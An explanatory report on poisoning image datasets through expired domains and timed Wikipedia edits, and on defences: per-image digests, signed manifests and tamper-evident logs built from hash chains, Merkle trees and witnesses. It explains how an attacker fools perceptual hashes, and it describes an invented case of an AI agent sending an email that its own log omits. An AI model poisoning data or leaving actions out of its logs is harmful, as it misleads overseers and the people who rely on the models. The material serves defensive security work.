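An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year to count downloads. They counted only visitors who requested at least 90% of a dataset's URLs on those domains, and found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered every request with an error message instead of an image.

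An attacker can do damage with far fewer than 40,000 images. In a local copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. An image-recognition model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. A second attack, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

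The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. In CC3M, where they had the original images, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. Their search of LAION-400M was weaker because they had no original images for comparison and could inspect only a sample of the affected domains.

Expired domains are still common. In the April 2026 crawl, 2.9% of the URLs, or nearly 11 million, failed because the domain name was unknown. Some of these failures may have been temporary, and it is unclear how many of the names an attacker could have bought.

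### A digest for each image

Carlini and colleagues proposed that the publisher add the SHA-256 digest of each image to the list. The downloading software hashes each image as it arrives and discards any whose digest does not match the one listed. The buyer of an expired domain would then need a second preimage to get a different image accepted.

They contacted the publishers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets gained digests. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, also lists a SHA-256 digest for every image, with the note "Safeguard for data poisoning". But three large datasets released after the first version of the study had no digests. LAION's more recent video dataset has 1.3 billion URLs, and its announcement does not mention digests among the released files.

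Publishing digests helps only if people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, another dataset of faces, already had digests before the study, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Most people now use img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests in the study. Carlini and colleagues added a verification option to it. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the program computes a SHA-256 digest of each image by default but does not compare it with the publisher's unless the user asks, so it would record the digest of an attacker's image without warning the user.

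The program also resizes images to 256 × 256 pixels by default, which changes their bytes. A lab has to check the images against the publisher's digests before resizing them, then compute new digests to protect its stored copy.

Carlini and colleagues report that LAION published SHA-256 digests, whereas LAION's own account mentions MD5 and SHA-1. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on sabotaging training data, recommends keeping a clean master copy with SHA-256 or SHA-512 digests. It overstates the danger of MD5 when it warns that an attacker may easily add bytes to a poisoned file until its digest matches the original's. To produce that match, the attacker must have made the original image too.

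### Exact and perceptual hashes

Websites often resize or recompress images, which changes their bytes and digests even though the pictures look the same. Carlini and colleagues measured this effect on CC3M, using copies of the images downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests.

A lab that enforced the digests would have lost 62% of the images it could still download. An attacker with $1,000 could have replaced at least 2,600 images. The lab would have discarded 1.8 million changed images, nearly all of them probably harmless, to exclude a few thousand malicious ones. The loss might also skew the dataset, since a website that re-encoded one of its images probably re-encoded them all.

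A perceptual hash is designed to stay the same, or nearly the same, when an image changes slightly. A simple version divides the image into squares and records a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. Suppose four squares have brightness 200, 90, 60 and 150. The average is 125, so the hash is 1001. After re-encoding, the values might be 198, 91, 62 and 149, which give the same hash.

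An attacker can exploit the same tolerance. Suppose a harmful picture has the values 130, 140, 70 and 120, which average 115 and give the hash 1101. The attacker darkens the second square from 140 to 100. The average falls to 105, and the hash becomes 1001, which matches the original's hash.

Perceptual hashes used in practice are more complicated but have a similar weakness. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes how to alter an image slightly so that it gets a chosen hash. The method works especially well on hashes computed by neural networks, such as Apple's NeuralHash. Repeated trial and error works against others, such as PDQ. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, which can identify harmless changes but would not stop a determined attacker.

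A lab can reduce the loss by also checking who owns each domain. When Carlini and colleagues searched for past attacks, they looked for changed images on domains that had new owners. A lab could apply the same test and accept exact matches from any domain, but changed images only from domains that still have their original owner. This would keep many re-encoded images and exclude changed images from people who bought expired domains. It would not stop someone who breaks into a website, or an original owner who turns hostile.

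Storing the images is the surest way to avoid the trade-off. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose publisher hosts the images itself and replaces any that it has to remove, so everyone can download the same bytes. This is easier with public-domain images, because a publisher may have no right to redistribute copyrighted or private ones.

### When 5% of the images have vanished

Suppose a publisher lists 10 million medical images, and 500,000 of them have disappeared by the time a lab downloads the dataset. The publisher could have computed one digest over all the images in order, or one digest for each image.

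| | One digest for the whole dataset | One digest per image |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 bytes | 320 MB |
| 5% of the images are missing | The check fails | 9.5 million images pass, and the lab knows which 500,000 are missing |
| An attacker has also replaced 1,000 images | The check fails in the same way | The lab rejects those 1,000 |
| The publisher deletes some entries | Needs a new digest | The remaining digests stay valid |

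The digest of the whole dataset is useless here, because the lab cannot tell harmless losses from an attack. If each image has a 95% chance of surviving, independently of the others, even a dataset of 100 images has only a 0.6% chance of being complete. Facebook's additive digest, LtHash, does not help by itself, because the lab would need the hash of each missing image to subtract it from the total.

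Hashing images in groups causes the same problem on a smaller scale. By default, img2dataset packs up to 10,000 images into each archive, which would give 1,000 archives here. One digest per archive is enough to protect the lab's own stored copy. But if the publisher listed only archive digests, almost every archive the lab assembled would be missing about 500 images, so its digest would not match.

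LAION also used digests of individual images to clean its dataset. It compared them with more than 16 million digests of known abuse images and URLs from child-protection organisations, plus a list from the Stanford researcher, and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of the images. LAION calls this number an upper bound on the links to material known to its partners, but the true number could be higher because an exact digest would miss a known image that a website had re-encoded. A perceptual hash is better for finding such near-copies.

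An attacker who buys several medical websites could still withhold every picture of one disease, and the digests would show only that the pictures were missing. The lab should therefore keep its own list of the images it received. Naming the public list does not identify the training data. If two labs are each missing a random 5% of the images, they have only about 90% of the list in common, though in practice they will often be missing the same images.

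### Signing the list

The publisher can sign a manifest of every URL, caption and image digest so that nobody can replace digests or swap captions on the hub undetected. LAION once released a version of its list with hashes of each URL and caption, but these can't be used to check whether an image has changed.

Carlini and colleagues assume that the publisher is honest and gives everyone the same list. To rely less on this assumption, they suggest recording the URLs, captions and digests in a public log, so that a compromised publisher could not secretly give one lab a different list.

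The OpenSSF Model Signing format can also cover datasets. In the conference talk *From Model to Trust*, Maruseac (2025) proposed recording models, datasets and related files in one manifest. If a dataset is distributed as a list of links to images, the manifest would protect the list, and the digests in the list would protect the images.

The photograph standard C2PA offers another format. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends different arrangements for different datasets:

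- **A single file** gets one Content Credential, which is C2PA's name for a signed record that includes the file's digest. Since most datasets are text or binary files that cannot hold the record, it goes in a separate file.
- **Many files** get one top-level credential that names each file as an ingredient. An image can also have its own credential, for example from the photographer.
- **A large collection** gets a signed array of URLs and digests, which suits a list of links.

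C2PA also suggests separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation sets. An attacker who moved test questions into the training set would inflate the model's scores without altering any item. Reordering the training data can also harm the model, so the guidance allows for signing the small batches used in training.

Publishers should check the guidance's examples before copying them. One example labels a digest as SHA-1, but the document labels the same value as SHA-256 elsewhere.

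The guidance draws on *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), which argues for authentication because statistical tests for poisoned data miss some attacks and raise false alarms. A digest check detects any change to the data, but it can also raise false alarms, as it did with CC3M.

### What the security agencies recommend

In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *AI Data Security*. The agencies advise that an organisation should sign the original version of its data, and that anyone who later revises it should sign the revision. They also recommend quantum-resistant signatures for data used in training and fine-tuning, a recommendation that looks more urgent since the warnings of December 2026.

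When the organisation takes in a dataset, it should also check the data for harmful material as far as possible and then sign the dataset. It should keep the data in a signed, append-only database where feasible. If it permanently crops or resizes an image, it should store the result as a new entry. Before each training run, it should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should stop the run and audit the database.

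The agencies adopt Carlini and colleagues' proposal for lists of links. Publishers should attach a digest to every item and periodically download the items again to check for changes. Users should discard any item that does not match its digest, despite the losses this would cause in a dataset like CC3M.

The agencies also want publishers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. This certificate makes the publisher accountable, but it covers only the compromised material that the publisher has found.

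### Poison that was there before the digest

A digest can only reveal changes made to an image after somebody computed the digest, so it doesn't help if the attacker changed the image earlier.

| When the attacker changes the image | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the publisher collects it | The digest matches the poisoned image |
| After collection, but before the publisher computes the digest from a new download | The digest matches the poisoned image |
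| After the publisher computes the digest | The lab rejects the image if it checks |
| After the lab has stored it | The lab's own manifest reveals the change |

The second row describes a real risk. LAION finished collecting LAION-5B in 2022 but didn't compute its digests until early 2023. It had discarded the original images, so it presumably had to download them again. If an attacker had bought a domain in the meantime, LAION would have published the digest of the attacker's image. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by its release day 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000. Publishers should therefore hash each image when they first download it.

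Even immediate hashing does not help if the attacker acts before collection. Carlini and colleagues showed this with Wikipedia, which publishes a downloadable copy of its English edition twice a month. The copying software goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes, and make a harmful edit just before then. A volunteer may remove the edit an hour later, but it remains in the published copy.

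Without editing Wikipedia themselves, the researchers used past edits and copying times to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. This estimate ignores limits on how fast one person can edit. The estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Every later download of the poisoned copy would match Wikipedia's digest and any signature on it.

The remedy is to give editors more time. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch a harmful edit, about 90% of articles would be safe from an edit made at a random time. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. The researchers estimate that extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of harmful edits caught from 50% to 90%. An edit that looks correct to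 human readers but misleads a model could still go uncorrected.

General web crawls are harder to protect because nobody has a trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This would exclude a lot of genuine material that appears only once. The agencies advise organisations not to use such data if they cannot vet it.

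If someone later discovers a poisoned image, they can use its digest to find exact copies in other datasets. Maruseac wants to link signed records of models and datasets so that a company can look up which of its models were trained on poisoned data. When a dataset is a list of links, this works only if each lab has recorded the digests of the images it actually trained on.

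## Logs of training, evaluation and use

A lab that discovers a poisoned image can trace it to the affected models only if its training logs are complete and unedited. Logs are harder to protect than a model's files. A released file should never change, so any change in its digest is a warning. But a log's digest changes with every new entry, so a new digest could mean either that someone added a legitimate entry or that someone altered earlier ones.

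The party that keeps the log may also be the one that wants to alter it. A lab has little reason to forge its own releases, but it may have a strong reason to edit a record of its own mistakes. Suppose it keeps this log while testing version 2 of the hospital's model:

1. Testing of version 2 begins.
2. Adult doses: passed.
3. Children's doses: failed.
4. Drug interactions: passed.
5. Version 2 approved for release.

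Someone at a lab might delete the third of five log entries after a child receives the wrong dose. If the lab signed each entry separately, the other four signatures would still be valid and the log would look complete. Numbering the entries before signing them would expose the gap, unless the person who deleted the entry can use the signing key. With the key, that person could renumber the last two entries and sign them again.

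### Chaining the entries

A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it. Next to each entry xᵢ, the software stores the digest

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ),

starting from a fixed value h₀. Suppose someone deletes the third entry and changes nothing else. A verifier working through the log gets h₂ after the second entry and then computes H(h₂ ‖ x₄). The stored value is H(h₃ ‖ x₄), so the two don't match. Editing or swapping entries breaks the chain in the same way.

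But hashing needs no key, so whoever deleted the entry can recompute the two digests after the gap and produce a valid chain of four entries. Truncation, or cutting off the newest entries, is even easier, because the first three entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain. A verifier can detect these changes only if someone saved a later digest, such as h₅, where the editor cannot alter it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for AI agents that lets operators copy the latest digest to outside storage for this reason.

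In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions at ten positions. A hash chain revealed edits and deletions at every position except the last entry. This result overstates how well a hash chain protects a log, because the simulated attacker evidently didn't recompute the later digests. In a harder test, a second recorder wrote an alternative history that was internally consistent. Checking the chain never detected it, but comparing the history with digests published earlier on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly) always did.

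### Keys that the logger erases

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combine a hash chain with a MAC whose key keeps changing. They had in mind devices that contact a trusted machine only occasionally, such as an electronic wallet that connects to a bank. The device and the trusted machine start with the same secret key, K₁. For each entry, the device does the following:

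1. Compute the chain digest hᵢ.
2. Compute a tag on hᵢ with the current key, Kᵢ.
3. Hash Kᵢ with a fixed label to get Kᵢ₊₁, then erase Kᵢ.

An intruder who breaks in after the fifth entry finds only K₆. To hide the deletion of the third entry, the intruder would need to make new tags with K₃ and K₄, and recovering those keys from K₆ requires finding preimages. The trusted machine can derive every key from K₁, so it will detect the wrong tags. Protecting earlier log entries from a later break-in is called forward security, and Bellare and Yee (2001) also use changing keys to provide it.

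The intruder can still write false entries from the sixth onwards. The scheme also fails if the lab keeping the log is dishonest, because it can save K₁ instead of erasing it. As with any MAC, the tags can't convince a judge who doesn't trust everyone who has held the key.

In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik describe two further weaknesses, which they say Bellare and Yee's scheme shares. One is truncation. If the intruder deletes the last three entries, the tags on the first two remain valid, and the trusted machine can't detect the deletion without an expected entry count. The intruder must then prevent new entries, because a new third entry would need K₃, but a log with no new entries may not look suspicious. Schneier and Kelsey's device writes a closing entry when it finishes a log, and an intruder can't forge that entry at an earlier position, but this doesn't help while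 the log is still open.

The other weakness arises when an auditor reads the log on the device and sends only the last tag to the trusted machine for checking. The intruder changes entry 3 to "passed", recomputes the chain from there, and adds entry 6 with a valid tag under K₆. The last tag passes the check even though the tags on entries 3 to 5 are wrong, so the trusted machine has to check every tag.

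Ma and Tsudik counter truncation by folding each new tag into a single running tag and erasing the individual ones. An intruder who wanted to cut the log back to two entries would need the running tag from that moment, which no longer exists. However, checking one entry requires processing the whole log.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine can send each log entry there. Training clusters and hospital servers usually have such a connection, so changing the log's keys over time is most useful for devices that work offline. Cryptography can reveal deletion but can't prevent it. Prevention takes something like a paper printout, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

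### Merkle trees with signed roots

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's keeper holds the signing key and may be dishonest from the start. Their log is a Merkle tree. After adding an entry, the keeper signs the new root together with the entry's number and gives the result to outsiders.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree with a given root. Outsiders also need a consistency proof, which shows that the log with the new root begins with exactly the entries the old root covered. RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives a standard procedure.

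Suppose an auditor saved the root after the third test entry. Write Lᵢ for the digest of entry i, and P for H(L₁ ‖ L₂). Leaving out the prefixes that separate entries from pairs, the saved root is

R₃ = H(P ‖ L₃),

and the root of the honest five-entry log is

R₅ = H(H(P ‖ H(L₃ ‖ L₄)) ‖ L₅).

The consistency proof contains four digests, P, L₃, L₄ and L₅. The auditor combines P and L₃ and checks the result against R₃, then combines all four and checks the result against R₅. If both match, the first three entries must be the same in both logs unless someone has found a collision, because both calculations use the same P and L₃.

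If the lab deletes the third entry, the root of the remaining four is H(P ‖ H(L₄ ‖ L₅)). To connect this root to R₃, the lab would need a value X for which H(L₃ ‖ X) = H(L₄ ‖ L₅), which would be a collision in H. The auditor can show a judge both signed roots and challenge the lab to connect them.

The lab could have deleted the entry without being detected before anyone outside received a root covering it. It can still truncate any entries written since the last root that an outsider saved. Crosby and Wallach therefore want everyone who adds an entry to get a signed root back and pass it to an auditor at once. If the log's keeper knows that nobody will check a particular root, it can tamper with the entries under it.

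They tested a prototype in 2009 on one core of a 2.4 GHz processor. They took 4 million entries from 13 of their department's servers and replayed them 20 times to get 80 million.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average inclusion proof for a random entry | 3,100 bytes |
| Consistency proof | 1,200 to 2,500 bytes |
| Entries added per second, with a signed root for each | 1,750 |
| Entries added per second, with signing done elsewhere | 10,500 |
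| Consistency proofs made per second | 10,500 to 18,000 |
| Inclusion proofs made per second, recent entries in memory | 8,600 |
| Inclusion proofs made per second, random entries on disk | 32 |

To prove that a random entry is in a hash chain of the same length, the keeper would have to send an average of 40 million digests, or 800 MB. The tree nearly doubled storage, from 14.0 GB to 27.6 GB, partly because it also held data for searching. The prototype used SHA-1 and an old signature scheme, so its speeds are a poor guide to those of current systems. Still, it could handle entries far faster than the servers produced them, which was about ten a second.

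### Different logs for different people

A lab that expects bad results could keep two logs from the start, showing the auditor the one that records the failed test and the hospital the one that omits it. The lab only appends to each log, so the auditor and the hospital both receive valid consistency proofs. They discover the deception only if they compare root hashes.

A witness, an outside party that remembers the last root it approved for a log, can make that comparison for them. When the keeper presents a new root, the witness checks the consistency proof and then adds its own signature, called a cosignature. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but detecting two versions of the log takes several witnesses, because the keeper could show each version to a different one. *tlog cosignature*, a specification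 for these signatures, suggests that users check cosignatures from a quorum of witnesses before trusting an inclusion proof.

The quorum has to be more than half of the witnesses. Suppose the hospital and the auditor use the same list of 15 witnesses and each requires 8 cosignatures. Two conflicting logs would need 16 cosignatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If each required only 7, the lab could get the cosignatures for each log from a separate group of honest witnesses. If each required 11, at least 7 witnesses would have to be dishonest for both logs to be accepted.

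The table shows what each method does about the deleted test result, assuming that whoever tampers with the log can use any key still on the machine, and that the auditor and the witnesses received a root covering the third entry.

| Method | Intruder deletes the entry and repairs the log | Lab does the same | Newest entries cut off | Lab keeps two logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
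| Hash chain with no outside copy | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| MAC with erased keys | Detected | Missed if the lab saved old keys | Missed while the log is open | Missed if the lab saved old keys |
| Merkle log, roots saved by one auditor | Detected | Detected | Detected, except for entries since the last saved root | Missed |
| Merkle log with a quorum of witnesses | Detected | Detected | Detected, except for entries since the last cosigned root | Detected |

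Few witnesses are available so far. The *Can I Get A Witness* article reports 15 purpose-built devices with custodians around the world, but a single team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so the witnesses are less independent than 15 separately run ones would be. According to another page from transparency.dev, the team's cloud witnesses are staging versions and a production witness is in preparation.

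Organisations that can't agree in advance on whom to trust can publish roots on a blockchain instead. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publishing one root per 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a low-fee network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, publishing at this interval leaves up to 100 seconds of entries open to truncation. Publishing after every ten events shortens that to 10 seconds but raises the low-fee cost to $22.95.

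### Training records

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed statement for each training run. The statement identifies the data, code and settings, gives the start and end times, and includes a checksum of the training log. The checksum protects the log only after the lab computes it. If the lab does this at the end of a three-month run, an engineer has had three months to remove an embarrassing entry. The lab can shorten this period to minutes by sending roots to witnesses during the run. For a log of 100,000 training steps, a consistency proof contains at most 18 digests (576 bytes).

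A lab also needs to connect the logs of different stages. In *Atlas* (2025), the system that Spoczynski and Melara connected their GPU hashing to, each stage signs a record of what it did and sends it to a transparency log. The record includes the digests of the signed records for the stage's inputs. A verifier can therefore trace a model back to its data, and nobody can replace an earlier record without breaking the links from later ones.

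*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) argues that tamper-evident systems protect their records but often don't record which individual examples were used in training. A lab needs that information to find the models trained on a particular poisoned image.

A complete training log can also be fabricated. A verifier can test it by repeating part of the training. In Proof-of-Learning, the trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and the verifier reruns some of the intervals and compares the results with the logged checkpoints. *SciCheck* (2026), which adapts the method to scientific research, cites later work showing that an attacker can fabricate a log that passes with less work than honest training requires. A successful rerun is therefore useful evidence against mistakes but weaker evidence against deliberate fraud.

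### Evaluation results

A lab can hide a failed test by never logging it. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of passing the test on children's doses each time. If the lab runs the test ten times, it has an 89% chance of at least one pass. It can then log only a passing run, and every consistency proof will succeed because no log entry was deleted or changed.

The lab can make this harder by logging a plan before testing starts. The plan gives the digests of the model's manifest and the test set, the number of runs, and the pass mark. Once witnesses have cosigned a root that covers the plan, a missing result is easy to notice. The lab could still run the test in private first and log a plan only when it expects to pass, so it is better for an outsider to run important tests, using questions that the lab hasn't seen.

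Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that anyone making a claim about an evaluation should name the exact version tested and compare the result for each data source with a trivial baseline. The example is a set of rules for detecting AI agents that have more permissions than they need, tested on 1,187 configurations from six sources. The rules had an overall F1 score of 0.654, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. Scores for individual sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601 overall and did slightly better than the rules on two sources. A signed log containing only the overall score would therefore mislead a buyer, even though the score is accurate.

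### Logs of AI agents

An agent can take thousands of actions a day, so its log must be quick to write. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its hash-chained log recorded about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. That is 93 times slower than adding unprotected entries to a list in memory. But each event still took only about 22 microseconds, while a call to a model usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

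Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for their full system. These figures are totals, although the researchers describe them as overhead in their abstract. A plain log took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection and the more detailed format together added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. On 38 actions from real coding agents, the added time was about 14 microseconds. Preparing a root for the blockchain took about 30 milliseconds, but this happens only once every 100 events and can run in the background.

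The detailed format is useful in itself because it has separate, searchable fields for the action the model proposed, the safety rules that applied, any human approval, the command that ran, and its effects. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only that one.

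A hospital's agent log will contain patient data that the hospital may later have to erase, and erasing it would break an ordinary hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this problem by encrypting the stored sensitive content and chaining only its digest and the decision about each action. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content, and the chain remains valid. If the content is easy to guess, the hospital should hash it with a random value and erase that value too.

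Crosby and Wallach's tree lets the log's keeper delete whole entries and prove that it kept every entry of an agreed kind. In one test, they took 14 seconds to delete about 98% of the log, keeping only the entries from a single server.

### False entries and missing events

Zhao describes an invented case in which a company's AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, somebody may have deleted the entry and rebuilt the chain, or a person may have used the account.

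Zhao proves that no analysis of the agent's own log can settle such questions. If the log would be the same whether or not the agent sent a forbidden email, no check of that log alone can reliably rule one out. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the log's digests don't change this, because they cover only the entries that the agent submits.

An experiment that Zhao cites gave the same result in practice. It introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by the software that ran an agent. The software's own hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

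The remedy is a second record, written by a system that the agent can't control or avoid. For the company, that system is the mail gateway. For the hospital, it could be the patient-record system, which can log every request the model makes. An auditor compares the two records to find actions that the agent's log omits and actions that appear only there, which may never have happened. The comparison can't reveal actions missing from both. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, so that outsiders can check that it is running the published program.

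These mechanisms also cannot detect a false entry that someone adds in the normal way. If an engineer misreads a result and logs "passed", the entry still gets a valid tag, a place in the tree and cosignatures from witnesses, who never read the contents. The mechanisms then preserve the mistake, and the engineer should correct it by adding a new entry so that readers can see both. Similarly, a human approval in a log shows that someone clicked a button under a certain account, but not that they understood what they were approving.

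### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law from July 2026, postponed the logging duty. According to Zhao, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether the hospital's summarising model counts as high-risk depends on how the hospital uses it.

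Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic tamper evidence. A text file that an administrator can edit might therefore satisfy the recording duty, though other parts of the Act deal with security. Zhao adds that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them.

Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval. Under an internet draft on identity for AI agents, audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", but the draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty. A hospital that wants a tamper-evident log, with roots sent to someone other than the supplier, has to ask for it in the contract.
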